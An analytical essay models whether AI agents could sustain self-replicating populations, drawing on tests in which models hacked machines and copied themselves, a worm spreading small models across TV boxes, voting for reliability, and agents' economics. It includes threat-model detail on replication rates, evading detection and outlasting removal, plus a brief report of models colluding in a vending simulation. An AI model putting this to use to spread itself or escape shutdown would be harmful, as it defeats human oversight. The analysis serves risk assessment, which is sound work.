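The team also ran one chain without intervening. They started Qwen3.6-27B on a rented machine in Canada, and it copied itself to machines in the United States, Finland and India in turn. The three hops took 2 hours and 41 minutes, about 54 minutes each. The last copy was still working when the researchers stopped the experiment. At a success rate of 33% per hop, only about one chain in 27 would get this far. The paper describes only this chain and mentions no failed ones, so the result can't be used to estimate how often three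 hops in a row would succeed.

### A single line compared with a branching population

The researchers had set up each machine in this chain so that it led to exactly one next target. Suppose that every copy makes one attempt and then stops. R is then equal to p, so it can't exceed 1, and the line ends at the first failure. The average number of successful hops is

p + p² + p³ + … = p / (1 − p).

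If each copy had one chance to make one further copy, the line would average about 4.3 successful hops at an 81% success rate and 0.5 at 33%. Even at 99%, it would end after 99 hops on average. Agents would therefore have to be nearly perfect to sustain a population that grows in a single line.

It is wrong if copies can try again. With four attempts per copy, a 33% success rate gives R = 1.3. A single founder's line then has a 57% chance of lasting, calculated as for the founder with ten attempts. At a 6% success rate, a copy needs 17 attempts to replace itself on average.

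The test had too few runs to establish whether R would exceed 1 with four attempts. Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 16 of 48 runs, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 22% to 47% for its true success rate, and so a range of 0.9 to 1.9 for R. GPT-5.1 had no successes in 85 runs, but its true rate could still be above zero.

Opus 4.6's 81% success rate can't be used in this way because the copies it made were of Qwen3.5-122B, not Claude. With four attempts, it would make an average of 3.2 copies. Each copy, with a 19% success rate and four attempts of its own, would make an average of only 0.77 more, so the population would die out after about 14 copies. A Claude agent could instead give its copies access to Claude through Anthropic's service, but the team did not test this, and Anthropic could cut off all such copies at once.

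Palisade's public simulator shows how much difference branching can make. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, it combines the measured success rates and times with an unlimited supply of targets, and Opus produces 13,000 copies within 12 hours. Nearly the same number results if every copy makes an attempt every 45 minutes and succeeds 81% of the time. The population then grows by a factor of 1.81 per round on average, and after 16 rounds

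1.81^16 ≈ 13,000.

Palisade calls the simulator's result an upper limit because real targets would be harder to find and better defended. The match suggests that the simulator also applies Opus's success rate to every generation. If the founder succeeded 81% of the time but the Qwen copies succeeded only 19% of the time, the same 16 rounds would produce about 65 copies.

### Which part of the calculation the objections change

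Outside experts thought the result was less dramatic than it sounded. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence describes the agents' work as a series of fairly standard steps in a computer break-in. Antoine Casanova-Mazet of HIM Business School calls the system "a worm with a planner attached". Neither description is relevant to whether the copies could sustain themselves, since the Code Red worm spread to hundreds of thousands of machines without a planner. Objections to the test conditions matter more, and Air and colleagues raise most of them themselves.

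The targets were easy because each had one simple flaw, had no security software, and stored login details where real web applications rarely keep them. Harder targets would lower p, but only by making the first four milestones harder to reach. If Qwen3.6-27B had gained full control in 10% of its attempts instead of 58%, and had then installed a copy at the same rate as in the test, p would have been about 6% and it would have taken 17 or 18 attempts on average to produce a copy.

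The researchers also supplied the address of a machine with suitable GPUs. On the internet, a copy would have to find one, and they consider this the most likely bottleneck. If every machine a copy examines counts as an attempt, the need to search lowers p drastically. The time per attempt would also fall, because a copy could quickly rule out a machine without GPUs. Suppose one machine in a hundred is suitable and checking each machine takes a minute. Finding a target would then take 100 minutes on average. If the attempt itself takes another 50 minutes and succeeds 33% of the time, a copy would make a new one every seven and a half hours on average. Nobody has measured how many machines are both suitable and vulnerable, so the real time could be far longer.

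No defenders intervened during the test. Defenders can lower p by blocking attempts and lower a, the number of attempts per copy, by removing copies early. If they blocked half of Qwen3.6-27B's otherwise successful attempts, p would fall to 17%, and each copy would need six attempts to replace itself, which would take up to six hours if each took an hour. Copies might have much longer than that, since Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days before companies detect an intrusion. A copy that made one attempt an hour for ten days would make 240, so a success rate of 0.4% would be enough if it could find that many targets. But the owner of an expensive GPU server might notice an intruder much sooner.

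Critics quoted by Live Science expect copying to be detected, because moving hundreds of gigabytes through a monitored network would look suspicious. A model's size also limits how many machines can run it, and so how many useful attempts each copy can make to replicate. Watkins thinks a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could not feasibly copy itself, because of the hardware it needs. This objection is weaker for small models. Qwen3.6-27B ran on a single GPU, and *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reports that a still smaller model got inference running on eight of nine types of cheap device.

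Finally, the agents copied themselves because the researchers had told them to. That instruction affects whether a first copy ever starts, but not p or a. Air and colleagues note that UK AISI saw no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its own tests. Watkins is more worried about criminals who use AI agents to speed up familiar attacks. A criminal could supply the first copy and its instructions, and start again whenever a line of copies died out.

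## Anthropic's test of small models spreading across cheap devices

The smallest model that copied itself in Palisade Research's test, Qwen3.6-27B, ran on a data-centre GPU. TV boxes and other household devices are far more common and often poorly secured, but they are much slower. In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman, of the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous behaviour, reported three experiments on whether small models could run on such hardware and spread across it. At the speed they measured on TV boxes, an attempt requiring 20,000 tokens of output would take 14 hours. A copy that lasted five days could make eight such attempts, so more than one in eight would have to succeed.

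### Three separate experiments

*AI学会“寄生繁殖”了，Anthropic用15台破电视盒子养活大模型* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology site 爱范儿, describes copying as four stages: finding a device, gaining control of it, getting a model to run there, and continuing from the new device. In the first experiment, which tested the third stage, a model with 9 billion parameters got inference running on eight of nine types of hardware. Not all of them were cheap. They included a Jetson Nano (a small, low-power computer), a Mac and a machine with a high-end RTX 4090 graphics card. This stage is hard because the model has to choose compatible software and deal with errors particular to each machine, and one unsolved problem can stop the attempt.

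Eight out of nine is a count of hardware types, not a per-attempt success rate. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that when small models left notes for later copies, success at the set-up task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. Useful notes can apparently make a copy more capable than its parent without any change to the model. In Palisade's test, by contrast, success fell from one hop to the next although the weights stayed the same.

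For the second experiment, the team bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes for about $55 each and ran a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 across them. Each box had 4 gigabytes of memory, too little for the whole model, so each held some of the model's layers and passed its results to the next. Together they produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, or about 34,000 a day. The experiment tested only whether the boxes could run the model, not whether the model could spread.

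The third experiment tested whether an AI worm could spread across eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices behind a firewall. The researchers placed the worm on one machine and told it to find the others, copy itself to them and get a model running on each. GLM-5.2, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the only open-weight model that completed the task, reaching all eight machines in four of five trials. Zhou and Freeman write that stronger models can do this too. They probably mean Claude Opus 4.8, which Red Code's *Anthropic warns self-replicating AI could spread to your smart devices* (2026) lists among the tested models. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them.

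Four out of five is the share of trials the worm completed, not its success rate per attempt, and a complete trial required seven new installations. If the worm had only one attempt at each machine, it would need to succeed about 97% of the time to complete 80% of trials, but with up to five attempts at each, a 50% success rate would be enough. Because there were only five trials, the 95% confidence interval for the share completed is also wide, from 28% to 99%.

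### How speed and survival time set the number of attempts

The number of attempts a copy gets is the time it survives divided by the time an attempt takes. The replacement threshold, which is one divided by the number of attempts, is therefore roughly

time per attempt / survival time.

Assuming an attempt takes 20,000 tokens, it lasts about 14 hours at 0.39 tokens per second. A device that stays available for five days allows eight complete attempts, so p must exceed 12.5%.

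A model that usually fails could meet this standard. At the threshold success rate of 12.5%, a model would fail five attempts in a row about half the time, so a few failed trials can't establish that a small model is below the threshold. If the model gets inference running in 45% of its attempts, the other stages together need to succeed 28% of the time. If notes from earlier copies raise that 45% to 84%, the other stages need to succeed only 15% of the time.

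This calculation treats one box as one copy, but the 0.39 tokens per second came from 15 boxes working together. If a copy needs 15 boxes and each successful attempt captures one, the copy has to succeed 15 times to replace itself. The table shows both versions, assuming owners clean every device after the same length of time.

| Time until owners clean a device | Complete attempts | Threshold if a copy needs one box | Threshold if a copy needs 15 boxes |
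|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1 | 100% | out of reach |
| 5 days | 8 | 12.5% | out of reach |
| 30 days | 50 | 2% | 30% |

If owners clean their devices after a day, even a perfect agent can only replace itself, so the population cannot grow. If they take a month instead of five days, R rises about sixfold. A better model would have to raise p from 12.5% to 78% to have the same effect.

A faster model has the same effect as longer survival. At twice the speed, a copy could make 16 attempts in five days, and the threshold for a one-box copy would fall to about 6%. Longer attempts would raise the threshold. The AI-driven worm of June 2026 made hundreds of calls to its model for each target, so 20,000 tokens per attempt may be too low. At the original speed, an attempt of 100,000 tokens would take three days, so a device that lasted five days would allow only one. These figures also leave out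 the time the model takes to read its input.

Fewer than 15 boxes might be enough to run the model. The weights of a 26-billion-parameter model take up about 13 gigabytes when stored at four bits per parameter, a common form of compression. Five boxes have 20 gigabytes of memory in total, though each needs some of it for its own system. If five boxes ran the model at the same speed as 15, the threshold at five days would be 5/8, or 63%.

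Splitting a model across devices also makes each copy more fragile. Even a small failure rate per device matters, because the copy needs all of its devices to keep working unless it has spares or can move a lost device's work to another. Suppose that devices drop out at random, after five days on average. A copy running on 15 devices would then lose its first after an average of eight hours, and all 15 would survive a 14-hour attempt only 17% of the time.

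A very small model avoids the problem by fitting on one device, but it is likely to make more mistakes. In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Saxton (2026) describes trying a 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 on a home computer with 4 gigabytes of memory. The compressed model took up 768 megabytes. Saxton gave it three rules and a list of three devices it could control. It followed the rules but then tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist. The test was informal, but the task was much easier than copying.

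### Doubling time against removal

Zhou and Freeman expect a population of small models on cheap devices to double within days. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices*, reports their estimate that each copy would take a day or more to make. Whether the population grows depends on how fast defenders remove copies.

Let D be the doubling time if nobody removes any copies, and H the time in which defenders remove half of the existing ones. While vulnerable devices are plentiful and each copy runs a constant risk of removal, the actual doubling time is given by

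1/(actual doubling time) = 1/D − 1/H.

The population grows if H, the time defenders need to remove half the copies, is longer than D, the population's doubling time without removals, and shrinks if H is shorter. If D is three days and H is a month, the population would still double every 3.3 days. If H is four days, it would double every 12 days, and if H is two days, it would halve every six days. A small improvement in the speed of removal therefore matters most when H and D are close.

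Slow growth gives defenders time to prepare. A population that doubled every three days would take about nine weeks to grow from one device to two million. Kimwolf, a network of hijacked devices that Stanciuc describes as mostly off-brand Android TV boxes, is about that size. By contrast, the Slammer worm infected most of its targets before network operators could react.

Internet providers could also detect large files moving between devices that do not normally communicate, and quarantine the affected customers. Quarantine by a large provider would remove many copies at once, so their risks of removal would not be independent. A population with no central server could still regrow from the remaining copies. If defenders removed 99% of the copies but left the devices as vulnerable as before, a population with a three-day doubling time would return to its former size in about 20 days.

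Even a large population would have little computing power. According to Stanciuc, a network the size of Kimwolf would match only about 40 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre GPUs, or 50,000 devices per GPU. Capturing more devices would let the population make more attempts at once, but each copy would still run slowly unless it used many more devices, which would leave fewer for other copies.

### The forecast for the end of 2026

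At the time of the experiments, the open-weight model that could complete the copying test was too large for cheap devices, and the models that fit were not reliable enough. Zhou and Freeman forecast that small models would reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate. Small models that carry their own weights from device to device "may be possible soon after".

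According to 爱范儿, the forecast is based on a historical rate of 13.7 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. At that rate, the score would rise about three points between the publication date, 12 October, and the end of the year. If that was the remaining gap, progress at half the historical rate would delay the forecast date only until March 2027.

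The link between the index and copying is less certain than the rate of progress. Two models with the same overall score can differ in how often they make mistakes over a long series of steps, and such mistakes stopped the small models. Matching GLM-5.2 is also not the same as reaching the replacement threshold. A much weaker model might be enough on devices that stay infected for a month, but even a model as good as GLM-5.2, running at 0.39 tokens per second, could not sustain a population on devices that owners clean every day if attempts took 14 hours.

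A more recent result suggests that small models are still improving quickly. In *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too* (November 2026), Willison repeated an example from a paper about what advanced models such as GPT-6 Astra can learn from another neural network's raw weights. Qwen 3.8 27B, which is within the 30-billion-parameter limit, could also interpret the weights. However, the example required analysis without tools, whereas copying requires a model to use tools over many steps and recover from errors. Running Qwen 3.8 27B through the eight-machine test would give much more direct evidence about the forecast.

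Palisade's results from May are more relevant to the question. Qwen3.6-27B had a 33% success rate, so a model of this size can carry out the steps in sequence when the target has a data-centre GPU and an easily exploited flaw. The forecast depends on whether such a model can do the same on slow, unfamiliar devices with little memory.

### The critics and the limits of the experiments

Gregory Kurtzer, founder of Rocky Linux and head of the software company CIQ, called the experiment "engineered to succeed". Nolan quotes him objecting that the researchers' own software launched the agents, that the agents had instructions to spread, and that the target machines required no login. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reports similar objections from the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and from Brandon Vigliarolo of The Register, a technology news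 site. Critics also object that the model directing the copying ran elsewhere.

Zhou and Freeman acknowledge most of these limits. They describe the result as an upper bound on real-world success because the machines had an open port that required no login. They also say the directing model ran on a separate server because the imitation devices were too small for it. Saxton quotes them as saying, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator." The disagreement is mainly about whether the results justify the warning that such a replicator may be months away.

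The missing login matters less for cheap TV boxes than it would for well-managed computers. Kimwolf infected more than two million devices without needing a language model to work out each attack, so many real boxes were evidently easy to take over. A worm would still have to find them, and p would be lower than in the test because some boxes would have better protection or already belong to another criminal network.

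As in Palisade's test, the instructions affect whether a first copy starts, but not p or the number of attempts. Kurtzer's point does count against treating the experiment as evidence that a model would start spreading on its own, which the experiment did not test.

The objection about the directing model is much more serious. GLM-5.2 could not run on the devices, so the worm must have installed a smaller model there. The new installations could not continue the copying by themselves, and switching off the server would have stopped the spread. Kurtzer is therefore right that the experiment did not show self-replication in the sense needed for a self-sustaining population. The warning that such a population would have no central point to shut off applies to the replicator Zhou and Freeman forecast rather than the one they tested.

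Because GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server, the experiments also did not measure the success rate and the number of attempts together. The TV boxes' speed did not limit GLM-5.2 as it spread through the network, since the boxes ran a different model that did not have to spread. Nobody has tested an agent that combines GLM-5.2's success rate with the small models' low hardware requirements. Estimating R would require running the directing model on the captured devices, counting every attempt, and measuring how long real devices stay infected.

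## A million-step task completed by voting among unreliable model calls

An agent that often fails can repeat a whole attempt until one succeeds, as in the retries considered for Palisade Research's copying test, provided it has a way to recognise success. It can also use voting, repeating each step and acting on the most common answer, which requires the right answer to be the most common one. In November 2025, researchers used voting to complete a puzzle of more than a million moves without an error, although their model made roughly one mistake per thousand moves.

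### Von Neumann's reliable machine

The mathematician John von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, showed how to build a reliable computing machine from parts that sometimes fail. The lectures appeared in print in 1956. The basic part, called a majority organ, receives the same signal over three lines and passes on whatever at least two of them carry. If each line is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, at least two are wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³. Lines that are each wrong 10% of the time therefore give a wrong majority only 2.8% of the time. The organ itself also fails with probability ε, so its output is wrong with probability

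ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

If ε is 1%, one round of voting lowers the error from 10% to 3.7%, and a few more rounds bring it close to 1%. If ε is one sixth or more, the error approaches 50% over repeated rounds, however accurate the original signals were.

Under the best conditions, the highest tolerable failure rate is one sixth. The first complete design that von Neumann could prove reliable needs parts that fail less than 0.73% of the time. It triples the number of parts with each step of the calculation, so a calculation 160 steps deep would need about 2 × 10^76 parts. A second design sends each signal over a large bundle of lines and tolerates failure rates of up to 1.07%. With parts that fail 0.5% of the time, a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need bundles of 14,000 lines to run for eight hours between errors. Increasing the bundles to 17,500 lines would make it 1,600 times as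 reliable.

These results assume parts fail independently and at a constant rate. Von Neumann called the constant rate unrealistic and thought real failures would depend on each other. Without bundles, a machine cannot be more reliable than its last part, because nothing corrects that part's errors.

### A million moves, one call at a time

In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, a player uses three pegs to move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025) reports that reasoning models asked to solve the whole puzzle failed completely beyond about eight disks.

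*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that gave each move to a separate model call. The call received a fixed strategy, the previous move and the current position, and returned the next move and the resulting position. MAKER sampled answers for each step until one was three votes ahead of every other. It discarded responses that were longer than 750 tokens or wrongly formatted, because these often came from confused reasoning.

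The model was gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that does not reason at length before answering. The team chose it by estimating each model's cost for the whole puzzle, including the extra votes its errors would require. More expensive reasoning models would have cost thousands of dollars more even if they had never made a mistake. MAKER made every move correctly. Three votes per move required at least 3.1 million calls, and additional votes on disputed moves added very little to that total.

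The benefit of voting follows from a short calculation. Suppose that a call gives the right answer with probability p and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer, and that an answer wins once it leads by k votes. If the right answer wins after n wrong votes, it has n + k right ones, and that particular sequence of votes has probability p^(n+k) × (1 − p)^n. Swapping all right and wrong votes gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability p^n × (1 − p)^(n+k). Whatever n is, the first sequence is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as the second. The right answer therefore wins that many times as often as the wrong one, and a step fails with probability

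1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))^k).

At p = 0.99, a single call per move would produce about 10,500 mistakes over the whole puzzle. With a lead of 3, a step fails once in 970,300 times, so the chance of finishing all the moves without an error is about 34%. With a lead of 4, the chance is about 99%. The table shows what less accurate models would need.

| Accuracy of a single call | Lead needed for a 90% chance of finishing the puzzle | Average calls per move |
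|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 3 | 3 |
| 99% | 4 | 4.1 |
| 90% | 8 | 10 |
| 60% | 40 | 200 |
| 51% | 403 | about 20,000 |

Voting stops helping once each call is wrong half the time. This limit is much higher than von Neumann's because ordinary software counts the votes and almost never makes a mistake, whereas his majority organ was as unreliable as the other components. The right answer can even win with less than half of the votes if the wrong answers differ from each other.

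Voting also depends on splitting the task into small steps. If each call had to produce 1,000 moves at 99% accuracy per move, only about one call in 23,000 would get them all right, so a vote would hardly ever include two correct answers.

Meyerson and colleagues completed the full puzzle once. At an accuracy of 99.9%, the formula gives a 99.9% chance of success with a lead of 3, so the result is what one would expect if errors were independent. Errors were mostly independent. In two test runs on the same 10,000 moves, the model never got the same move wrong in both. In the full run, however, some moves were much harder than others for no obvious reason, and one took 18 votes. The paper prints two wrong answers to this move. In both, the model had read one peg's stack from the wrong end and so moved the wrong disk, but the answers gave different positions after the move. Because votes had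 to match exactly, they counted as separate answers, which made it easier for the right one to get ahead.

Every call received a strategy that works, so the model did not have to find one. In a smaller experiment, agents also decided how to break up multiplication problems, and voting raised their success rate on six-digit numbers to 95%.

### What voting could do for a copying attempt

If an agent gets each step of a 100-step copying attempt right 97.7% of the time, about 10% of attempts succeed. A copy that can pay for ten attempts then replaces itself on average (R = 1). If the agent instead repeats each step until one answer leads by two votes, it needs an average of 2.1 calls per step, and about 95% of attempts succeed. The same budget pays for 4.8 of these attempts, which raises R to about 4.5. Without voting, the agent would need 29 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success.

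The example assumes that model calls are the only cost and that the steps resemble moves in the puzzle. In Towers of Hanoi, the position of the disks and the previous move are all the information a call needs. Steps in practical work are harder to separate. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) studies tax calculations in which one wrong classification can distort later decisions about jurisdiction, rate and exemption. Voting on those later decisions does not repair the error, because every call starts from the same wrong classification.

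Voting also requires a way to tell whether two answers match. Two commands can be worded differently and have the same effect, and two sales offers will almost never be identical. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that a model could judge whether two answers are equivalent, but that judgement can be wrong too. Agents could instead discuss their answers, but this method has weaker guarantees. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) excludes general debate from its main error-correction model because the messages are "soft, persuasive, and sometimes confidently wrong".

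Finally, voting improves an agent's decisions but not the actions that follow. An agent can ask a model ten times whether to make a payment, but it should pay only once, and the provider may still reject the payment. Voting can't correct a failed payment, just as it can't correct a failure of the last part in von Neumann's machine.

### Mistakes that models share

Voting makes failure more likely on steps where a model usually makes the same mistake. Suppose an agent handles every step perfectly except one, where it gives the same wrong answer 80% of the time. A single call gets past this step 20% of the time, but a vote that requires a lead of 3 does so only 1.5% of the time. Ten independent attempts without voting would have an 89% chance of getting past it at least once. *Odds Law* (2026) proves a general version for simple majority votes. As the number of voters grows, the chance of a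 wrong majority approaches the share of cases in which a shared influence makes each voter more likely to be wrong than right.

A common way to measure the loss is to convert N votes into an equivalent number of independent ones,

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation between the voters' errors. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of competition mathematics, gives the example of eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3, which are worth only 2.6 independent votes. Telling the model to use a different strategy in each attempt did not solve the problem. At a correlation of 0.1, even a thousand votes are worth only about ten.

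Using different models helps less than one might expect. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong options at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

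Later studies found the same pattern when models judge other models' work. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and that the most accurate judges made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Mixing leading models with open-weight ones worked best. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions.

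These studies used questions that test knowledge or judgement, where a model can be consistently wrong. On the puzzle, the model mostly made occasional slips, which voting removes. A population of copies of one model could therefore use voting to correct slips in routine work, but it would gain little on problems the model misunderstands. Adding other models would require more memory or more suppliers.

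### Checkers that accept wrong answers

An agent that can recognise a right answer can find one by trying repeatedly, even when right answers are rare. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) notes that dependable checkers exist in only a few domains, such as formal proofs. Elsewhere, a check usually measures a substitute for success, so a wrong answer can pass.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured the effect on programming tasks. Models generated solutions until one passed a benchmark's standard tests, and the researchers then ran much more thorough tests on the accepted solutions. Weaker models more often produced programs that passed the standard tests but failed the thorough ones. Some could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, even with unlimited retries.

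The limit is easy to calculate for a single task. If 10% of attempts are correct, and the checker accepts all of these and 5% of the wrong ones, then 69% of accepted attempts are correct:

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05) ≈ 0.69.

More retries make the agent more likely to find something the checker accepts, but they do not raise the 69%. If only 1% of attempts are correct, the figure falls to 17%. A checker that sometimes rejects correct work is less harmful, because the agent only has to try again.

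When Stroebl and colleagues also counted a penalty for each wrong solution accepted, the best limit on the number of attempts was often below ten, even if attempts were free. For weak models and large penalties, the best limit could be zero.

Their models are now old, but better models still have the problem if the checker makes the same mistakes. In *Verification Trap* (2026), models started from a false premise about the task and wrote both the programs and the tests used to choose among them. When a correct program was available, 30 tests selected a wrong one almost as often as 5 did.

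### What a population can check

Much of the work of copying gives quick, clear feedback. An agent can send a request to a new server and see whether it responds, compare the copied weights with the original file, and ask the new copy to complete a simple task. Retries are most useful here because the agent knows when to stop. But a response does not prove that the copy can make further copies as reliably as its parent, and in Palisade's test later generations did worse.

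An agent would find it much harder to check whether a customer will pay. It can test software against written requirements, but the customer may want something else, distrust the seller or find a cheaper offer. Several models asked to predict the customer's decision may all make the same guess. An agent also cannot reliably check whether a hosting provider will close its account next month, or whether someone has already noticed the population, and one detection could end many copies.

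A payment shows that the customer was willing to pay, but it usually arrives only after the agent has covered the cost of the work. If one job in twenty leads to a payment, a copy has to complete twenty jobs on average to receive its first payment.

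## Agents that have to earn more than they spend

An agent that fails to copy itself usually loses only time, but one that fails at a paid job also loses the money it spent on the attempt, and its successful jobs have to cover that cost. Between October 2025 and November 2026, the highest success rate on a benchmark of freelance projects rose from 2.5% to 41.3%, which could be high enough for agents to make money on many of them. But when leading models started 15 real businesses at the end of November, all of them lost money.

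### The break-even rate

Suppose each attempt costs c and each success pays v. On average, n attempts cost nc and bring in npv, so an agent makes a profit only if

p > c / v.

An agent that spends $50 per attempt and earns $200 per successful job breaks even when 25% of its attempts succeed. The average cost of a success is the cost per attempt divided by the success rate, and the payment must be higher than that for the agent to earn more than it spends. Retries do not lower the break-even rate, because each one costs as much as the first attempt.

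A copy also has running costs. The condition in *Self-Sovereign Agent* counts server rental and transaction fees, and counts failures and retries separately. A copy that covers these costs can keep running, but it also has to pay for its replacement. If an attempt to set up a new copy costs $100 and succeeds 20% of the time, each working copy costs $500 on average. A copy that attempts 20 jobs before it shuts down has to save $25 per job for a successor, which raises the break-even rate from 25% to 37.5%. If it attempts only five jobs, the rate rises to 75%.

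### What freelance projects pay

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, collected 240 projects that human professionals had already completed, in fields such as game development, architecture and data analysis. Agents received the client's brief and files. An attempt succeeded if human evaluators judged the result acceptable to a reasonable client and at least as good as the professional's work. The best agent, Manus, succeeded on six projects (2.5%). In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported a success rate of 41.3% for that model at high effort, and 17.9% to 21.3% for three other models.

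An agent can spend at most p × v per attempt without losing money. The median project paid $200, but a few that paid much more raised the average to $633.

| Payment per successful project | Highest affordable cost per attempt at 2.5% | At 41.3% |
|---|---|---|
| $200 (median project) | $5 | $83 |
| $287 (average of the projects Manus completed) | $7 | $118 |
| $633 (average project) | $16 | $261 |

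The average payment per project overstates what agents earn per success if they succeed mainly at lower-paid projects. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects but earned $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%. If Fable 5.2's successes also pay less than average, it can afford less than $261 per attempt.

Actual costs vary widely between models. In November, Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive* (2026) listed Claude Sonnet 5.5, at maximum effort, as solving 40% of 30 programming tasks for $1,574.90, or $52 per attempt and $131 per success. In September, Android Developers listed GPT-6 Astra as solving 28% for $375.70, or $13 per attempt and $45 per success. The less reliable model was therefore the cheaper way to get a task done, provided that someone could tell which results were right.

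On a $200 job, an agent with these costs would break even at success rates of 26% and 6%. An agent with Fable 5.2's success rate and Sonnet 5.5's costs would make about $30 per attempt, while one with Manus's success rate would lose money even at GPT-6 Astra's costs. The comparison is rough because the freelance projects, half of which took a professional at least 11.5 hours, may need much more computing than the programming tasks.

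The benchmark also excludes work that requires talking to the client, and it starts after the client has hired someone, whereas a real freelancer has to win the job first. If each bid costs $1 in model use and one in fifty succeeds, winning a job adds $50 to its cost, and the break-even rate at Sonnet 5.5's costs rises from 26% to 51%.

An agent could avoid delivering some failed jobs by first checking for corrupted or unusable files, which Mazeika and colleagues found in 17.6% of the agents' results. Poor quality, which affected 45.6%, is much harder for an agent to detect.

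### How the cost of a success grows with the length of a job

A job that takes twice as long costs an agent about twice as much to attempt, but the agent is also less likely to finish it correctly. Let k be what the agent spends on work that would take a person one hour, t the length of the job in human hours, and h the agent's time horizon at 50% success. If the risk of failure stays constant throughout the job, the success rate is 0.5^(t/h), and the average cost of a success is

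k × t × 2^(t/h).

The projects in the Remote Labor Index paid about $22 per hour on average ($633 for 28.9 hours). The table assumes that k is $5 and h is 10 hours. Its last column shows the results if the risk of failure instead falls as the job goes on, using a success rate of 0.5^((t/h)^0.7).

| Length of job | Payment | Cost per success, constant risk | Cost per success, falling risk |
|---|---|---|---|
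| 2 hours | $44 | $11 | $13 |
| 10 hours | $220 | $100 | $100 |
| 20 hours | $440 | $400 | $308 |
| 40 hours | $880 | $3,200 | about $1,250 |
| 80 hours | $1,760 | $102,400 | about $7,800 |

With constant risk, the longest profitable job is

h × log₂(w / k),

where w is the hourly payment. This comes to about 21 hours here. Halving the cost of computing would add ten hours to it, whereas doubling the time horizon would double it. Cheap models therefore help most with short jobs. At a cost of $20 per hour instead of $5, the limit would be only 1.4 hours, but a client who paid $150 per hour would raise it again to 29 hours.

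In the model, the agent discovers a failure only after paying for the whole attempt, then starts again from nothing. An agent that noticed failures early would spend less. Dividing a 40-hour job into four ten-hour parts and retrying each separately would also reduce the expected cost, from $3,200 to $400, as long as the agent could recognise when a part was correct.

Companies can pay people to do this checking. If a reviewer paid $22 per hour spent one hour checking every five hours of work, each attempt would cost almost twice as much. A population without human help has to check its own work or let its customers discover the mistakes.

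### Agents that ran a business

An agent running a business also has to find customers, which the Remote Labor Index leaves out. *Vending-Bench 2*, by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in business, simulates a year of running a vending machine. The agent starts with $500, finds suppliers, sets prices and pays a $2 daily fee. The run ends if it misses the fee for more than ten days in a row. Suppliers may cheat or go out of business, deliveries can be late, and customers can demand refunds.

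In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average final balance of $15,515 over five runs, with a stated spread of ±$1,074. Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182, with a spread of ±$2,094. GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that spread through eight machines in Zhou and Freeman's copying test, ended with $8,314. According to Andon Labs, the best models used their tools at a steady rate all year and found good prices.

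These balances do not include the cost of running the model. An average run produces 60 to 100 million tokens of output, which would cost $1,500 to $2,500 at $25 per million tokens, and the input costs extra. GPT-6 Astra could probably cover this from its simulated profit. A weaker model could end the year with a positive balance and still have cost more than it earned.

Competition makes the simulation harder. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a version in which three models ran vending machines on the same street. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. The article gives Opus 5's average balance as $11,182, which is identical to its result without competitors, so the figure is probably a mix-up.

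Agents have done worse running real shops. In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude run a small office shop. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) reports that the shop lost money in its first phase through mistakes and discounts that customers could exploit. The second phase went better, but the team had changed the model, instructions, tools and division of roles all at once, so it is unclear which change helped.

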